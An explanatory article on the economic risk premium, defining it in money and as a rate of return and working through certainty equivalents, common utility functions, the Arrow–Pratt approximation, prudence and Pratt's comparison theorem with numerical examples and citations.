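# The risk premium: how it is defined, calculated and measured, and what it explains

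## What a risk premium is

A risk premium is the cost of a risk to the person who bears it. Decision theorists measure it in money, as the expected value a person would give up to avoid the risk. In finance it is a rate, the expected return on a risky asset minus the return on a safe one. A short formula converts one measure into the other, and economists use both to study insurance, share prices, bond yields and the wages of dangerous jobs.

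### The premium in money

A person with wealth of $100,000 faces the flip of a fair coin, gaining $50,000 on heads and losing $50,000 on tails. Economists call any such set of outcomes and probabilities a gamble, so the owner of an uninsured house holds a gamble too. The expected value of a gamble is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Here it is half of $150,000 plus half of $50,000, or $100,000, which is what the person already has. A gamble like this one, with an expected gain of zero, is called a fair gamble.

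Expected value alone gives the person no reason to avoid or seek the flip. Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, can provide one. It uses a utility function u(w), which assigns a number to each level of wealth w. A gamble's expected utility is the average of these numbers over its outcomes, again weighted by probability, and the person prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Suppose this person's utility is the natural logarithm of wealth.

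| Wealth | Utility (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|
| $50,000 (tails) | 10.820 |
| $86,600 for sure | 11.369 |
| $100,000 for sure | 11.513 |
| $150,000 (heads) | 11.918 |

Winning would add 0.405 to the person's utility and losing would take away 0.693. The expected utility of the flip is the average of 10.820 and 11.918, or 11.369, which is less than the 11.513 from declining it. A sure wealth of about $86,600 also has a utility of 11.369, so the person finds it as good as the flip. This is the certainty equivalent. The money premium, π, is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, or about $13,400 ($100,000 − $86,600).

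The same definition covers gambles that are not fair. For a person with wealth w and a gamble z, where z is the uncertain gain or loss and E stands for the expected value, π is the amount that satisfies

u(w + E(z) − π) = E(u(w + z)).

The left side is the utility of having the expected value minus the premium for sure. The right side is the expected utility of the gamble. The premium is stated in dollars because the units of utility are arbitrary. Doubling every number in the table, or adding seven to each, would not change any of the person's choices, so the shortfall of 0.144 between the flip and staying put has no meaning by itself. *The Theory of Risk Aversion*, an online guide, argues for the premium as a measure because an amount of wealth stays the same however one scales the utility function, and it can be compared between two people.

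A risk-averse person prefers receiving a gamble's expected value for sure to taking the gamble, so the money premium is positive. The premium is zero for a risk-neutral person and negative for a risk-loving person, who would pay to keep the gamble. With logarithmic utility, the premium is positive for every gamble because the curve of utility against wealth keeps flattening as wealth rises. In 1948, the economists Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage instead proposed a curve that flattens at low and high wealth and steepens in between, to account for people who buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

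The size of π therefore depends on the gamble, the person's utility function and how much the person owns. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, English translation 1954), the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that had an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. Bernoulli thought the poor man would do well to sell the ticket for 9,000 ducats, which is 1,000 less than its expected value, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. With logarithmic utility, a ticket holder should sell at that price if their other wealth is less than 40,500 ducats and keep the ticket if it is more.

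The size of the premium therefore depends heavily on what counts as wealth. Bernoulli included a person's capacity to earn. He argued that a beggar who makes ten ducats a year would refuse fifty ducats to give up begging for good, and that if the beggar held out for a hundred, his wealth was a hundred ducats. In the coin flip, the premium is $13,400 if the $100,000 is everything the person will ever have to live on. If the person also has future earnings worth $900,000 today, the premium for the same flip drops to about $1,250.

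In insurance, "premium" has another meaning: the whole price of a policy. *Another Type of Risk Aversion* (Zeckhauser and Keeler, 1970) gives the example of someone willing to pay $130 to insure against a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000. The expected loss is $100, and the money premium is the remaining $30. For a fair gamble such as the coin flip, the expected loss is zero, so the money premium equals the most that the person would pay for full insurance.

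Textbooks also differ on whether the person pays or receives the premium. *The Theory of Risk Aversion* defines it as the most a person would give up to be free of a risk, whereas a textbook chapter, *14.5 Uncertainty, Risk, and Insurance*, defines it as the compensation a person would require to bear one. The two amounts hardly differ for small risks, but they do for a risk as large as the coin flip. Someone already committed to the flip would give up $13,400 to escape it. Someone not committed would take it on for about $11,800 in advance, because the payment makes the person richer, and a richer person with logarithmic utility minds the same flip less. If the compensation comes only as a bigger prize, heads must pay $100,000 to make up for a loss of $50,000 on tails, which is an expected gain of $25,000. These figures all fit the formula above, but they differ because paying someone to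 accept a gamble, or raising its prize, changes the gamble to which the formula applies.

### The premium as a rate of return

In finance, the risk premium is the expected return on a risky asset minus the risk-free rate. The risk-free rate is the return on an asset with practically no chance of loss, for which analysts usually use the yield on a government bond. If a Treasury bond yields 3% and investors expect a share to return 8%, the share's risk premium is 5 percentage points.

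To get from dollars to a rate, turn the coin flip into something with a price. Suppose that a claim pays $150,000 or $50,000 a year from now, with equal chances, and sells today for $86,600. The buyer lays out $86,600 and expects $100,000 back on average, an expected return of about 15.5%. If the risk-free rate is zero, the whole 15.5% is the return premium. It is the money premium over again, as a fraction of the price: $13,400 divided by $86,600. (Dividing by the expected value of $100,000 instead gives 13.4%, which is a discount and not a return.)

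With a risk-free rate above zero the buyer must also earn interest for waiting. At a rate of 3% the certainty equivalent of $86,600 in a year's time is worth about $84,100 now. A buyer at that price expects a return of 18.9%, and subtracting the 3% leaves a return premium of 15.9 points. In general, where r is the risk-free rate and the price is the certainty equivalent discounted at r,

return premium = (1 + r) × π ÷ certainty equivalent.

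The return premium depends on the claim's price, and the most a person would pay depends on their wealth. At a risk-free rate of zero, a person with logarithmic utility and exactly $86,600 would be willing to pay at most all of it for the claim. A millionaire with the same utility function would pay up to about $98,750, and at that price the expected return is only 1.3%. The return premium on a traded asset therefore depends on the price that buyers and sellers settle on, and is not just one person's money premium expressed as a return. Because buyers and sellers can diversify away some risks but not others, the market rewards only some of the risks that people would individually pay to avoid.

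Both definitions depend on the word "expected", and it is easy to confuse the return investors expect with the return a borrower has promised. Suppose a company sells a bond for $100 and promises to pay $110 in a year, with a 5% chance that it will pay nothing. The promised return is 10%, which is 7 points above a risk-free rate of 3%. But the average payment is $104.50, so the expected return is 4.5% and the return premium is 1.5 points. The other 5.5 points compensate for the average loss from default, and even a risk-neutral lender would require them. Analysts often call the full 7-point credit spread a risk premium, although most of it in this example is not a reward for bearing risk.

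### The premium required and the premium offered

Suppose a contestant on a television game show can either open one of two doors, with $1,000 behind one and nothing behind the other, or take a sure $500. Opening a door also has an expected value of $500, so the show is offering no premium for taking the risk, and a risk-averse contestant takes the sure money. To encourage contestants to open a door, the producers raise the prize to $1,600, which increases the expected value to $800. The offered premium is the expected value of the gamble minus the sure alternative, so it is now $300.

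Whether $300 is enough depends on the contestant. The premium a contestant requires is the money premium described earlier, which is the expected value of the doors minus the contestant's certainty equivalent for them. With logarithmic utility, a contestant who owns $1,000 finds the doors as good as a sure $612, so the required premium is $188 and the contestant opens a door. A contestant who owns only $200 finds them as good as a sure $400. This contestant requires a premium of $400, which is more than $300, and so takes the money.

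A person should accept a gamble when the offered premium exceeds the required one. Since both premiums are measured from the same expected value, this is equivalent to accepting when the certainty equivalent exceeds the sure alternative. The rule also applies to getting out of a risk. If someone offers to release the person in the running example from the coin flip for a fee of $10,000, the sure alternative is $90,000. Keeping the flip then offers a premium of $10,000, which is less than the $13,400 the person requires, so the person should pay the fee. If the fee were $15,000, the person should keep the flip.

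Only the required premium depends on the contestant's attitude to risk. Anyone can calculate the offered premium from the terms of the deal. If the contestant accepts, the required premium was no higher than the offered one, and if the contestant refuses, it was no lower, but neither choice shows its exact size.

Finance writers often fail to distinguish between the two. In *The Equity Premium in 150 Textbooks*, Fernández reviewed how finance textbooks published between 1979 and 2009 treated the equity premium, the return premium on the stock market as a whole. Fernández identifies four meanings of the term: the premium shares earned in the past, the premium investors expect, the premium they require, and the premium implied by current share prices. Of the 150 books, 129 treated the expected and required premiums as the same. The recommended figures ran from 3% to 10%, and 51 books used different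 figures on different pages.

The expected premium arguably equals the required premium when the market is in equilibrium, but the two can differ for an individual investor at a given moment. If investors expected more from shares than they required, they would buy, and prices would rise until the extra was gone. But an investor who expects shares to beat Treasury bonds by 4 percentage points a year, and who requires 6 to tolerate the price swings on the amount they now hold, should sell some.

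The implied premium is an estimate of the extra return over Treasury bonds that shares offer at today's prices. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor who publishes such estimates, calculates the return investors would earn if they bought shares at current prices and received the cash that analysts expect. He then subtracts the Treasury bond rate. His estimate for the start of 2026 was 4.23%. An investor who accepts the cash forecasts still has to decide whether that premium is enough.

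### Where the idea came from

The coin-flip example goes back almost three hundred years to Bernoulli. In his version, two players with a hundred ducats each stake fifty on an even chance. He valued each player's position at the square root of 50 times 150, a little under 87 ducats, and concluded that both players lose more than thirteen ducats by entering a fair game. He called this "Nature's admonition to avoid the dice altogether". He was working on the St. Petersburg paradox, a puzzle his cousin Nicolas had posed in a letter of 1713 about a coin-tossing game that has an infinite expected value but that hardly anyone would pay more than a modest sum to play. Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013) report in *Risk and Choice* that a player with logarithmic utility and a wealth of 10 units would pay at most 2.88 units to play.

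Economists took up expected utility only in the 1870s, and by the early 1940s it had few defenders. Lengwiler (2008), in *The Origins of Expected Utility Theory*, remarks that the earliest statements of the theory were the most powerful. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern revived the theory in 1944 by deriving it from a set of axioms about preferences. In 1952 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published a paper now available in English as *On preferability* (2012). According to Mark Rubinstein, it contained the notion of absolute risk aversion and applied it to the premium for small bets. *De Finetti on Risk Aversion* (2009) examines how much credit de Finetti deserves for this and corrects some minor errors in his work. John Pratt's *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (1964, reprinted 1992) tied the premium for an arbitrary risk to a measure of how sharply the utility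 function curves. Kenneth Arrow arrived at the same measure independently and published it in 1965, and economists now call it the Arrow–Pratt index.

Economists still disagree about what the curve of the utility function represents. Bernoulli based it on the value of money to its owner. A thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Many economists have since assumed that expected utility theory treats risk aversion and the declining value of extra money as the same thing. Alaoui and Penta (2025) argue in *What's in a u?* that the theory keeps them distinct, and that a person's attitude to risk depends partly on the declining value of money and partly on a separate attitude to "pure risk". Two people could then get the same benefit from each extra dollar and still require different premiums for the coin flip.

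## Calculating the premium from a utility function

Anyone who knows a person's wealth, the person's utility function and the terms of a gamble can calculate the money premium in five steps:

1. Fix the person's wealth before the gamble.
2. Add each possible gain or loss to it, to get a list of final wealth levels.
3. Look up the utility of each level and average these utilities, weighting each by its probability.
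4. Find the sure wealth that has this average utility. This is the certainty equivalent.
5. Subtract the certainty equivalent from expected final wealth.

The steps solve Pratt's defining equation for the premium, u(w + E(z) − π) = E(u(w + z)). Step 3 gives the right side. Step 4 finds the wealth that has this utility, which is the amount inside the brackets on the left. If no formula gives that wealth, it can be found by trial and error. Utility always rises with wealth, so a guess is too high if its utility exceeds the result of step 3 and too low if it falls short.

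With logarithmic utility, the steps give the coin flip a certainty equivalent of $86,600 and a premium of $13,400. A more risk-averse person with the same $100,000 might have the utility function u(w) = −1/w. The utility of $150,000 is then −1/150,000 and the utility of $50,000 is −1/50,000. Their average is −1/75,000, so the certainty equivalent is $75,000 and the premium is $25,000. The utilities can be negative because their scale is arbitrary.

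The flip is a fair gamble, so expected final wealth equals starting wealth. The two differ when a gamble isn't fair. Suppose the person with logarithmic utility starts with $100,000 and has a 1% chance of losing $50,000. The average utility is 0.99 × 11.513 + 0.01 × 10.820, or 11.506, which is the utility of about $99,309. Expected final wealth is $99,500, so the premium is $191. Subtracting $99,309 from starting wealth instead would give $691, which is the most the person would pay for full insurance, including $500 for the expected loss.

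Only the final wealth levels enter the calculation. The premium therefore stays the same if a sure amount moves from the gamble to the person's wealth, as *[Paper Note] Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, an online summary of Pratt's article, points out. Someone who has $100,000 and a ticket with an even chance of paying $100,000 or nothing will end up with $200,000 or $100,000. Someone who has $150,000 and wins or loses $50,000 on a coin flip will end up with the same amounts. With logarithmic utility, both have a premium of about $8,600. Any gamble can be turned into a fair one in this way, which is why proofs about the premium usually deal only with fair gambles.

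### Why a concave utility function means a premium above zero

A function is concave if a straight line between any two points on its curve never passes above the curve. If a person always prefers more wealth to less and their utility function is concave, the premium is never negative. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a concave function's values is never more than the function's value at the average of its inputs.

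Draw the tangent to the utility curve at expected final wealth, m. A concave curve never rises above its tangent, so for every final wealth level x,

u(x) ≤ u(m) + u′(m)(x − m),

where u′(m) is the slope of the curve at m. Now average both sides over the outcomes. The average of x − m is zero, because m is the average of x, and what remains is E(u(x)) ≤ u(m). The gamble has no more utility than its expected value for sure. The certainty equivalent is then no more than m, and the premium is at least zero. It is exactly zero only if the curve is straight across the whole range of outcomes.

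In the coin flip, the tangent to the logarithmic curve at $100,000 reaches 12.013 at $150,000 and 11.013 at $50,000, while the curve reaches only 11.918 and 10.820. The curve is below the tangent by 0.095 on heads and 0.193 on tails. The average of these gaps, 0.144, is the utility the person loses by facing the flip.

The converse also holds: if the premium is never negative for any gamble at any level of wealth, the utility function must be concave. Pick any two wealth levels, x and y, and a gamble that leaves the person with x with probability p and with y otherwise. If its premium is not negative, the person likes the expected value at least as much as the gamble, so

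u(px + (1 − p)y) ≥ p u(x) + (1 − p) u(y).

The right side is a point on the straight line between the two ends, and the left side is the curve at the same wealth. Since the inequality holds for any x, y and p, no such line passes above the curve. A person is therefore risk-averse if and only if u is concave, as Levin (2006) shows in *Choice under Uncertainty*. Inferring that u is concave, however, requires the inequality to hold for every gamble. On Friedman and Savage's curve, which steepens in the middle, some gambles have a positive premium and others a negative one.

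### Exponential utility

Concavity settles the sign of the premium, but its size depends on how sharply the curve bends. Economists measure the bend at wealth w by absolute risk aversion,

A(w) = −u″(w) ÷ u′(w),

where u′ is the slope of the utility function and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Dividing by the slope cancels the arbitrary units of utility. For logarithmic utility A(w) is 1/w, which at $100,000 is 0.00001 per dollar.

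The simplest assumption is that A is the same at every level of wealth. This gives exponential utility, u(w) = −e^(−Aw), and wealth then has no effect on the premium. The utility of w + z is e^(−Aw) times −e^(−Az), and the factor that contains wealth appears on both sides of Pratt's equation and cancels. For a fair gamble this leaves

π = ln(E(e^(−Az))) ÷ A.

If A is 0.00001, the average of e^(−Az) over heads and tails is 1.1276. Its logarithm is 0.1201, and dividing by A gives a premium of about $12,000. A person with $100,000 and a person with $100 million would both pay that much to avoid the flip.

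The formula becomes simpler still if the gamble follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The average of e^(−Az) for a fair normal gamble with variance σ² is e^(A²σ²/2), so

π = ½Aσ².

With this utility function, the formula is exact for a normally distributed risk of any size, whereas for utility functions in general it is only an approximation that works for small risks. A normally distributed gamble with a standard deviation of $50,000 has a premium of $12,500. The coin flip has the same standard deviation, but its premium is $500 lower because it cannot lose more than $50,000.

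Much of the appeal of exponential utility is convenience. An analyst can calculate a premium without knowing what the person owns. The function also works for negative wealth, which a normal gamble always makes possible and for which a logarithm does not exist. And it is the only option for anyone who wants wealth to drop out. Lewandowski (2013), in *Risk Attitudes, Buying and Selling Price for a Lottery and Simple Strategies*, proves that a person's decisions to accept or reject gambles are independent of wealth only if absolute risk aversion is constant. (Risk neutrality is the special case in which it is zero.)

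But the premium probably should depend on wealth. Levin compares himself with a Bill Gates who is identical apart from an extra $50 billion, and finds it natural that Gates would take any gamble that Levin would prefer to a sure $100. With exponential utility, Gates would also turn down every gamble that Levin turns down. This can be hard to see from the curve. Pennacchi observes in *Expected Utility and Risk Aversion* that its slope and bend both shrink towards zero as wealth grows, so a very rich person's curve looks flat. But the ratio of the two stays constant, and so does the premium.

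### Logarithmic and power utility

The main alternative is to hold constant relative risk aversion, γ, which is wealth times absolute risk aversion. Unlike A, γ has no units, so it is the same number whether one counts wealth in dollars or in cents. Constant relative risk aversion gives power utility,

u(w) = w^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ),

for any γ above zero except 1, where the formula would divide by zero. Logarithmic utility fills the gap. Pennacchi shows that if one first subtracts a constant from the power function, which changes no choices, it approaches the logarithm as γ approaches 1. The person with u(w) = −1/w has a γ of 2.

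| Relative risk aversion (γ) | Certainty equivalent of the coin flip | Money premium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $93,300 | $6,700 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | $86,600 | $13,400 |
| 2 | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| 5 | $59,300 | $40,700 |
| 10 | $54,000 | $46,000 |

As γ increases, the premium rises quickly at first and then levels off. It never reaches $50,000, because even the most cautious person would not give up more than they could lose in the worst outcome. The premium depends heavily on γ, and estimates of γ vary.

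Under power utility, if wealth and every gain and loss become ten times larger, so does the premium. Multiplying every wealth level by ten multiplies every utility by the same number (or, with logarithmic utility, adds the same number to each), and that number again cancels out. A person with logarithmic utility who stakes half their wealth on a fair coin always has a premium of 13.4% of wealth, which is $1,340 for someone with $10,000 and $134,000 for someone with $1 million. If the stake is instead fixed at $50,000, the premium falls as wealth rises. With γ = 2, it is $25,000 for a person with $100,000 and $2,500 for a person with $1 million.

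Both patterns are plausible. In Levin's example, someone would accept an even chance of losing 10% of their wealth or doubling it. Under power utility, they would always still accept if they were richer. Lewandowski (2014), in *Buying and selling price for risky lotteries and expected utility theory*, writes that many studies find that absolute risk aversion usually falls with wealth, and calls constant relative risk aversion "empirically well validated". According to *The Theory of Risk Aversion*, Arrow also expected absolute risk aversion to fall with wealth, but he expected relative risk aversion to rise, since people should become less willing to accept a risk that grows along with their wealth. Power utility fits only his hypothesis about absolute risk aversion, and exponential utility fits only the one about relative risk aversion.

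Another argument for logarithmic utility requires no assumption about how much people dislike risk. Lewandowski's 2013 article shows that a person with this utility function accepts a gamble exactly when its geometric mean return is at least 1. Logarithmic utility therefore follows from the rule that wealth should not shrink on average, where the average is the geometric mean. For two equally likely outcomes, the geometric mean is the square root of their product. The coin flip multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.5, so its geometric mean return is the square root of 0.75, or 0.866, and the person refuses it.

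The weak point of power utility is its behavior near zero wealth. When γ is 1 or more, utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so any chance of losing everything makes the certainty equivalent zero. Such a person would give up all but their last cent to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of ruin. When γ is below 1, the fall has a limit. A person with a γ of 0.5 and an even chance of doubling or losing their whole $100,000 would have a certainty equivalent of $50,000. The result for a γ of 1 or more looks absurd if zero wealth means an empty bank account, but less so if wealth includes the ability to earn a living, as Bernoulli proposed.

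### Why quadratic utility misleads

Quadratic utility makes the arithmetic easy. Take u(w) = w − w²/400,000. The average of this function depends only on the averages of w and w², so an analyst can calculate expected utility for any gamble using only the expected value and variance of final wealth. At $100,000, this function has an absolute risk aversion of 0.00001, like the logarithmic and exponential functions above, and its premium for the coin flip is a reasonable $11,800.

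Quadratic utility makes the premium grow with wealth. If the person has $150,000 instead of $100,000, the premium for the same flip rises to $20,700. The function also peaks at $200,000, beyond which more money lowers utility. Moving the peak further out makes both problems less visible at ordinary levels of wealth but does not remove them. Absolute risk aversion here is 1 divided by the distance to the peak, so it still increases as wealth rises toward the peak. *The Theory of Risk Aversion* reports that John Hicks and Arrow both criticized quadratic utility for implying that richer people are less willing to take risks.

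### Paying to avoid a risk, being paid to take it, and better odds

The person with logarithmic utility would pay $13,400 to get rid of the coin flip, but would need to be paid about $11,800 to take it on. A third measure is the lowest chance of winning at which the person would accept the bet, with the possible gain and loss kept equal. The table gives all three figures for a person with $100,000 under different utility functions.

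| Utility function | Would pay to shed the flip | Would need to take it on | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | $13,400 | $11,800 | 63.1% |
| Power, γ = 2 | $25,000 | $20,700 | 75.0% |
| Exponential, A = 0.00001 | $12,000 | $12,000 | 62.2% |
| Quadratic, peak at $200,000 | $11,800 | $13,400 | 62.5% |

The two dollar amounts are easy to confuse. *Dynamic Estimates Of The Arrow-Pratt Absolute And Relative Risk Aversion Coefficients* (2022) defines a single premium and describes it both as what the owner of a lottery would give up to avoid its risk and as what a prospective owner would demand to bear it. Of the utility functions in the table, this is correct only for exponential utility.

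To see why, let c be the smallest payment for which a person with wealth w would take on a fair gamble z. Then

E(u(w + c + z)) = u(w).

The left side is also the expected utility of someone with the same utility function who has w + c and already faces the gamble, so this person's certainty equivalent is w. Their expected wealth is w + c, so they would pay c to get rid of the gamble. The payment needed to take on a risk at wealth w is therefore the premium for getting rid of it at wealth w + c. Lewandowski's 2013 article proves the same relation for the buying and selling prices of any lottery.

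The rest depends on how the premium changes with wealth. Under logarithmic or power utility, the premium falls as wealth rises, so the payment a person needs to take on the flip is less than what the person would pay to get rid of it. Under exponential utility, the premium is the same at every level of wealth, so the two amounts are equal. Under quadratic utility, the premium rises with wealth, so the payment needed to take on the flip is the larger amount. With the peak at $200,000, the two quadratic amounts happen to be the same as the logarithmic ones, but in reverse order.

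The same effect separates the price at which a person would sell a lottery ticket from the price at which they would buy it. Suppose a person has logarithmic utility and $100,000 of wealth, not counting the ticket with an even chance of paying $100,000 or nothing. If they own the ticket, they would sell it for no less than $41,400. If they do not own it, they would pay no more than $38,200, because they start out poorer by the value of the ticket. Lewandowski's 2014 article stresses that, within expected utility theory, only such wealth effects can separate the two prices. It also cites a survey of experiments in which the selling price of lotteries was on average 2.1 times the buying price, compared with less than 1.1 times in this example. Lewandowski shows that the theory can produce gaps this large, but only if people treat a small sum set aside for gambling as their entire wealth.

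The chance of winning that makes a person willing to play comes from the same utility function. At even stakes of h, the required probability is

p = (u(w) − u(w − h)) ÷ (u(w + h) − u(w − h)).

With logarithmic utility, the required chance of winning is 0.693 ÷ (0.693 + 0.405), or 63.1%. The probability premium is the amount by which the chances must improve, but researchers measure it in different ways. *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large under Rank-Dependent Utility* (Eeckhoudt and Laeven, 2015) defines it as the increase over one half, which here is 13.1 percentage points. Pennacchi subtracts the chance of losing from the chance of winning, which gives 26.2 points for the same person.

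The expected gain from the flip at the required odds is 26.2% of the $50,000 stake, or $13,100, which is close to both dollar premiums but equal to neither. Eeckhoudt and Laeven show that for small stakes this expected gain is approximately the money premium. If the stake is only $1,000, the person with logarithmic utility would pay $5.00 to avoid the flip, would need $5.00 to accept it, and would play at a 50.25% chance of winning, which also gives an expected gain of $5.00.

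## Approximating the premium and comparing it between people

Calculating an exact premium takes the whole utility function and every outcome of the gamble. For a small risk, two numbers are nearly enough: the person's absolute risk aversion at their present wealth, A(w), and the gamble's variance, σ², which is the average squared distance of an outcome from its expected value. The premium is approximately half their product,

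π ≈ ½A(w)σ².

This is the Arrow–Pratt approximation. Pratt also proved that absolute risk aversion determines which of two people has the higher premium for a gamble of any size.

### Deriving the approximation

For a fair gamble z, the premium satisfies u(w − π) = E(u(w + z)). To get π out of the equation, replace the utility function near w with a Taylor series, a polynomial built from the function's slope u′, its bend u″ and its higher derivatives at w. On the left side, wealth moves from w by −π:

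u(w − π) = u(w) − πu′(w) + ½π²u″(w) − …

On the right side it moves by z, and averaging over the outcomes gives

E(u(w + z)) = u(w) + E(z)u′(w) + ½E(z²)u″(w) + ⅙E(z³)u‴(w) + …

The gamble is fair, so E(z) is zero and its term disappears. E(z²) is the variance. The two u(w) terms cancel. Keeping only the first term that remains on each side leaves

−πu′(w) ≈ ½σ²u″(w),

and dividing by −u′(w) gives the formula.

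The dropped terms have to be small compared with the ones kept. The premium is roughly proportional to σ², so the π² term is roughly proportional to σ⁴, and the z³ term is normally proportional to σ³. Both shrink faster than σ² as the gamble gets smaller. Suppose a person with logarithmic utility and $100,000 faces a fair coin flip to win or lose $10,000. The kept terms are each about 0.005 in size, and the π² term is 0.0000125. The z³ term is zero because the gain and the loss cancel, and the z⁴ term is 0.000025.

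| Fair coin flip for | Exact premium | Approximation | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $501 | $500 | 0.25% |
| $50,000 | $13,400 | $12,500 | 6.7% |
| $90,000 | $56,400 | $40,500 | 28% |

The approximation is excellent when a tenth of a person's wealth is at stake. It is poor when nine-tenths is at stake, because it uses the curve's bend at $100,000 and a logarithmic curve bends more sharply at the low wealth left after a big loss.

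An exercise in the textbook section *Risk Aversion* sharpens the estimate by keeping the π² term as well and solving the resulting quadratic equation, which gives

π ≈ (√(1 + A²σ²) − 1) ÷ A.

With logarithmic utility, including the π² term makes the estimates less accurate. The estimate drops to $11,800 for the $50,000 flip and to $34,500 for the $90,000 flip. The π² term lowers the estimate, but the omitted z⁴ term would raise it by more. The sharper formula is exact for quadratic utility, whose higher derivatives are zero, so $11,800 is also the premium that the quadratic function in the previous section gave for the $50,000 flip.

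Because the formula depends on the variance, halving the stakes cuts the premium to about a quarter. The person would pay $501 to avoid a flip for $10,000 and $125 to avoid one for $5,000. This requires a smooth utility curve, with no kink at present wealth. Zeckhauser and Keeler asked when the premium also grows faster than the stakes for large gambles. They expected an insurance buyer who would pay $130 to cover a possible loss of $1,000 to pay more than $260 to cover $2,000 at the same odds. For fair gambles, they proved that the premium per dollar at stake rises with the size of the gamble if absolute risk aversion never rises with wealth and relative risk aversion never falls. Under logarithmic utility, which meets both conditions, the premium per dollar at stake rises from 5 cents for the $10,000 flip to 63 cents for a $90,000 one.

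### Skewness and prudence

A coin flip for equal stakes is symmetric, but many risks are not. For these the z³ term matters, and keeping it gives

π ≈ ½A(w)σ² − ⅙E(z³) × u‴(w) ÷ u′(w).

The third moment, E(z³), measures skewness and is negative when the most extreme outcomes are losses. Logarithmic utility has a positive third derivative, so negative skewness raises the premium.

Suppose the person with $100,000 faces a 20% chance of losing $40,000 and an 80% chance of winning $10,000. A second gamble offers a 20% chance of winning $40,000 and an 80% chance of losing $10,000. Both are fair and have a standard deviation of $20,000, so the Arrow–Pratt approximation is $2,000 for each. The exact premiums are $2,558 for the gamble with the large loss and $1,685 for the one with the large gain. Adding the skewness term changes the estimates to $2,400 and $1,600, which accounts for most of the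 difference between the two exact premiums.

The strength of this effect depends on absolute prudence,

P(w) = −u‴(w) ÷ u″(w).

The ratio u‴/u′ in the skewness term is A times P. The economist Miles Kimball introduced prudence in 1990 to explain precautionary saving, the extra money people put aside when their future income becomes riskier. As Ewald (2026) recounts in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large: Beyond Arrow-Pratt*, Kimball showed that this saving depends on the third derivative of u.

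With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar adds 1/w to utility at wealth w. If a person will have $100,000 next year for sure, a dollar saved until then is worth 1/100,000. If the person faces the $50,000 coin flip, the dollar will be worth 1/150,000 after heads and 1/50,000 after tails, which is 1/75,000 on average. The risk makes saving a third more valuable, although expected wealth is the same. With quadratic utility, marginal utility falls in a straight line as wealth rises, so the coin flip doesn't change the average value of a dollar and gives no reason to save more. Because the third derivative of quadratic utility is zero, the two skewed gambles also have the same premium, about $1,980 for the quadratic function used earlier.

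Prudence is closely tied to a dislike of downside risk, which increases when risk shifts from the better outcomes to the worse ones while the mean and variance stay the same. Menezes, Geiss and Tressler proved in 1980 that only people whose utility has a positive third derivative dislike every such shift, according to *Direction and Intensity of Risk Preference at the Third Order*. Going from the gamble with the large gain to its mirror image is a shift of this kind, so anyone with a positive third derivative would pay more to avoid the gamble with the large loss. More downside risk always lowers the third moment, but a gamble can have a lower third moment without having more downside risk, as *Skewness Preference, Risk Taking and Expected Utility Maximisation* points out.

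### Large losses with small probabilities

A gamble can have a small variance because all its outcomes are small, or because its large outcomes are unlikely. Ewald shows that the approximation can fail in the second case however small the variance becomes. Let a person lose a fixed amount a with probability p, and otherwise win just enough to make the gamble fair. As p shrinks toward zero, so do the variance and all the higher moments. But the true premium divided by the approximation tends to

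2 × (u(w) − u(w − a) − a u′(w)) ÷ (−a²u″(w)),

which is generally not 1. With logarithmic utility and a loss of half of wealth, it is 2 × (0.693 − 0.5) ÷ 0.25, or about 1.55.

| Chance of losing $50,000 out of $100,000 | Exact premium | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $194 | $126 |
| 0.01% | $1.93 | $1.25 |

However unlikely the loss is, the person ends up with $50,000 if it happens, so the premium depends on the shape of the utility curve all the way down to $50,000. The approximation uses only the curvature at $100,000. As the probability of the loss approaches zero, the ratio of the exact premium to the approximate one approaches 1.03 for a loss of 5% of wealth, so the error is small. For a loss of half of wealth and a relative risk aversion of 2, the limit is exactly 2. The formula could therefore be far off in valuing protection against a house fire, even though the variance of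 the risk is low.

Pratt's assumptions already rule out this example, which Ewald presents as a limitation of the classical theory. Pratt assumed that the third absolute central moment, which for a fair gamble is the average of |z|³, is of smaller order than σ², so its ratio to the variance must go to zero as the gambles shrink. In Ewald's example the third moment is about a³p and the variance is about a²p, so their ratio stays at about a, which here is $50,000.

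Ewald quotes Pratt's condition but argues that even normally distributed risks violate it, because their third absolute moment is of order σ³. This is a mistake. σ³ is of smaller order than σ², since their ratio is σ, which goes to zero. For a normal risk, the third absolute moment divided by σ² is about 1.6σ, or $1,600 when the standard deviation is $1,000 and $16 when it is $10. Pratt's parenthetical remark that the third moment is ordinarily of order σ³ means that the condition ordinarily holds, but Ewald reads it as an admission that it does not.

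A stronger objection from Ewald is that Pratt's derivation expands one side of the equation in π and the other in z, and stops at different orders, so it needs a further argument that the omitted terms on both sides are negligible. Christian Gollier's derivation, which Ewald accepts, multiplies all the outcomes of a single gamble by a number k and treats the premium as a function of k. Differentiating the defining equation twice shows that at k = 0 the premium and its first derivative are zero and its second derivative is A(w)σ². For small k the premium is therefore approximately ½A(w)σ²k². Every outcome shrinks with k, including the rare disasters, so Ewald's example cannot arise.

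### Comparing two people

For small gambles, the approximation implies that a person with higher absolute risk aversion has a higher premium. Pratt's comparison theorem extends this to all gambles. For two people with utility functions u₁ and u₂, these statements are equivalent:

1. Person 1 has at least as much absolute risk aversion as person 2 at every level of wealth.
2. Person 1's premium is at least as high as person 2's for every gamble, whenever the two have the same wealth.
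3. u₁ is an increasing, concave function of u₂. In symbols, u₁ = g(u₂), where g is increasing and concave.

The third statement means that person 1's utility curve is person 2's, bent further by a concave transformation. For example, a person with a relative risk aversion of 2 has utility −1/w, which equals −e^(−ln w), a concave transformation of the logarithmic person's utility, ln w. Absolute risk aversion is 2/w for the first person and 1/w for the second, and their premiums for the $50,000 flip are $25,000 and $13,400.

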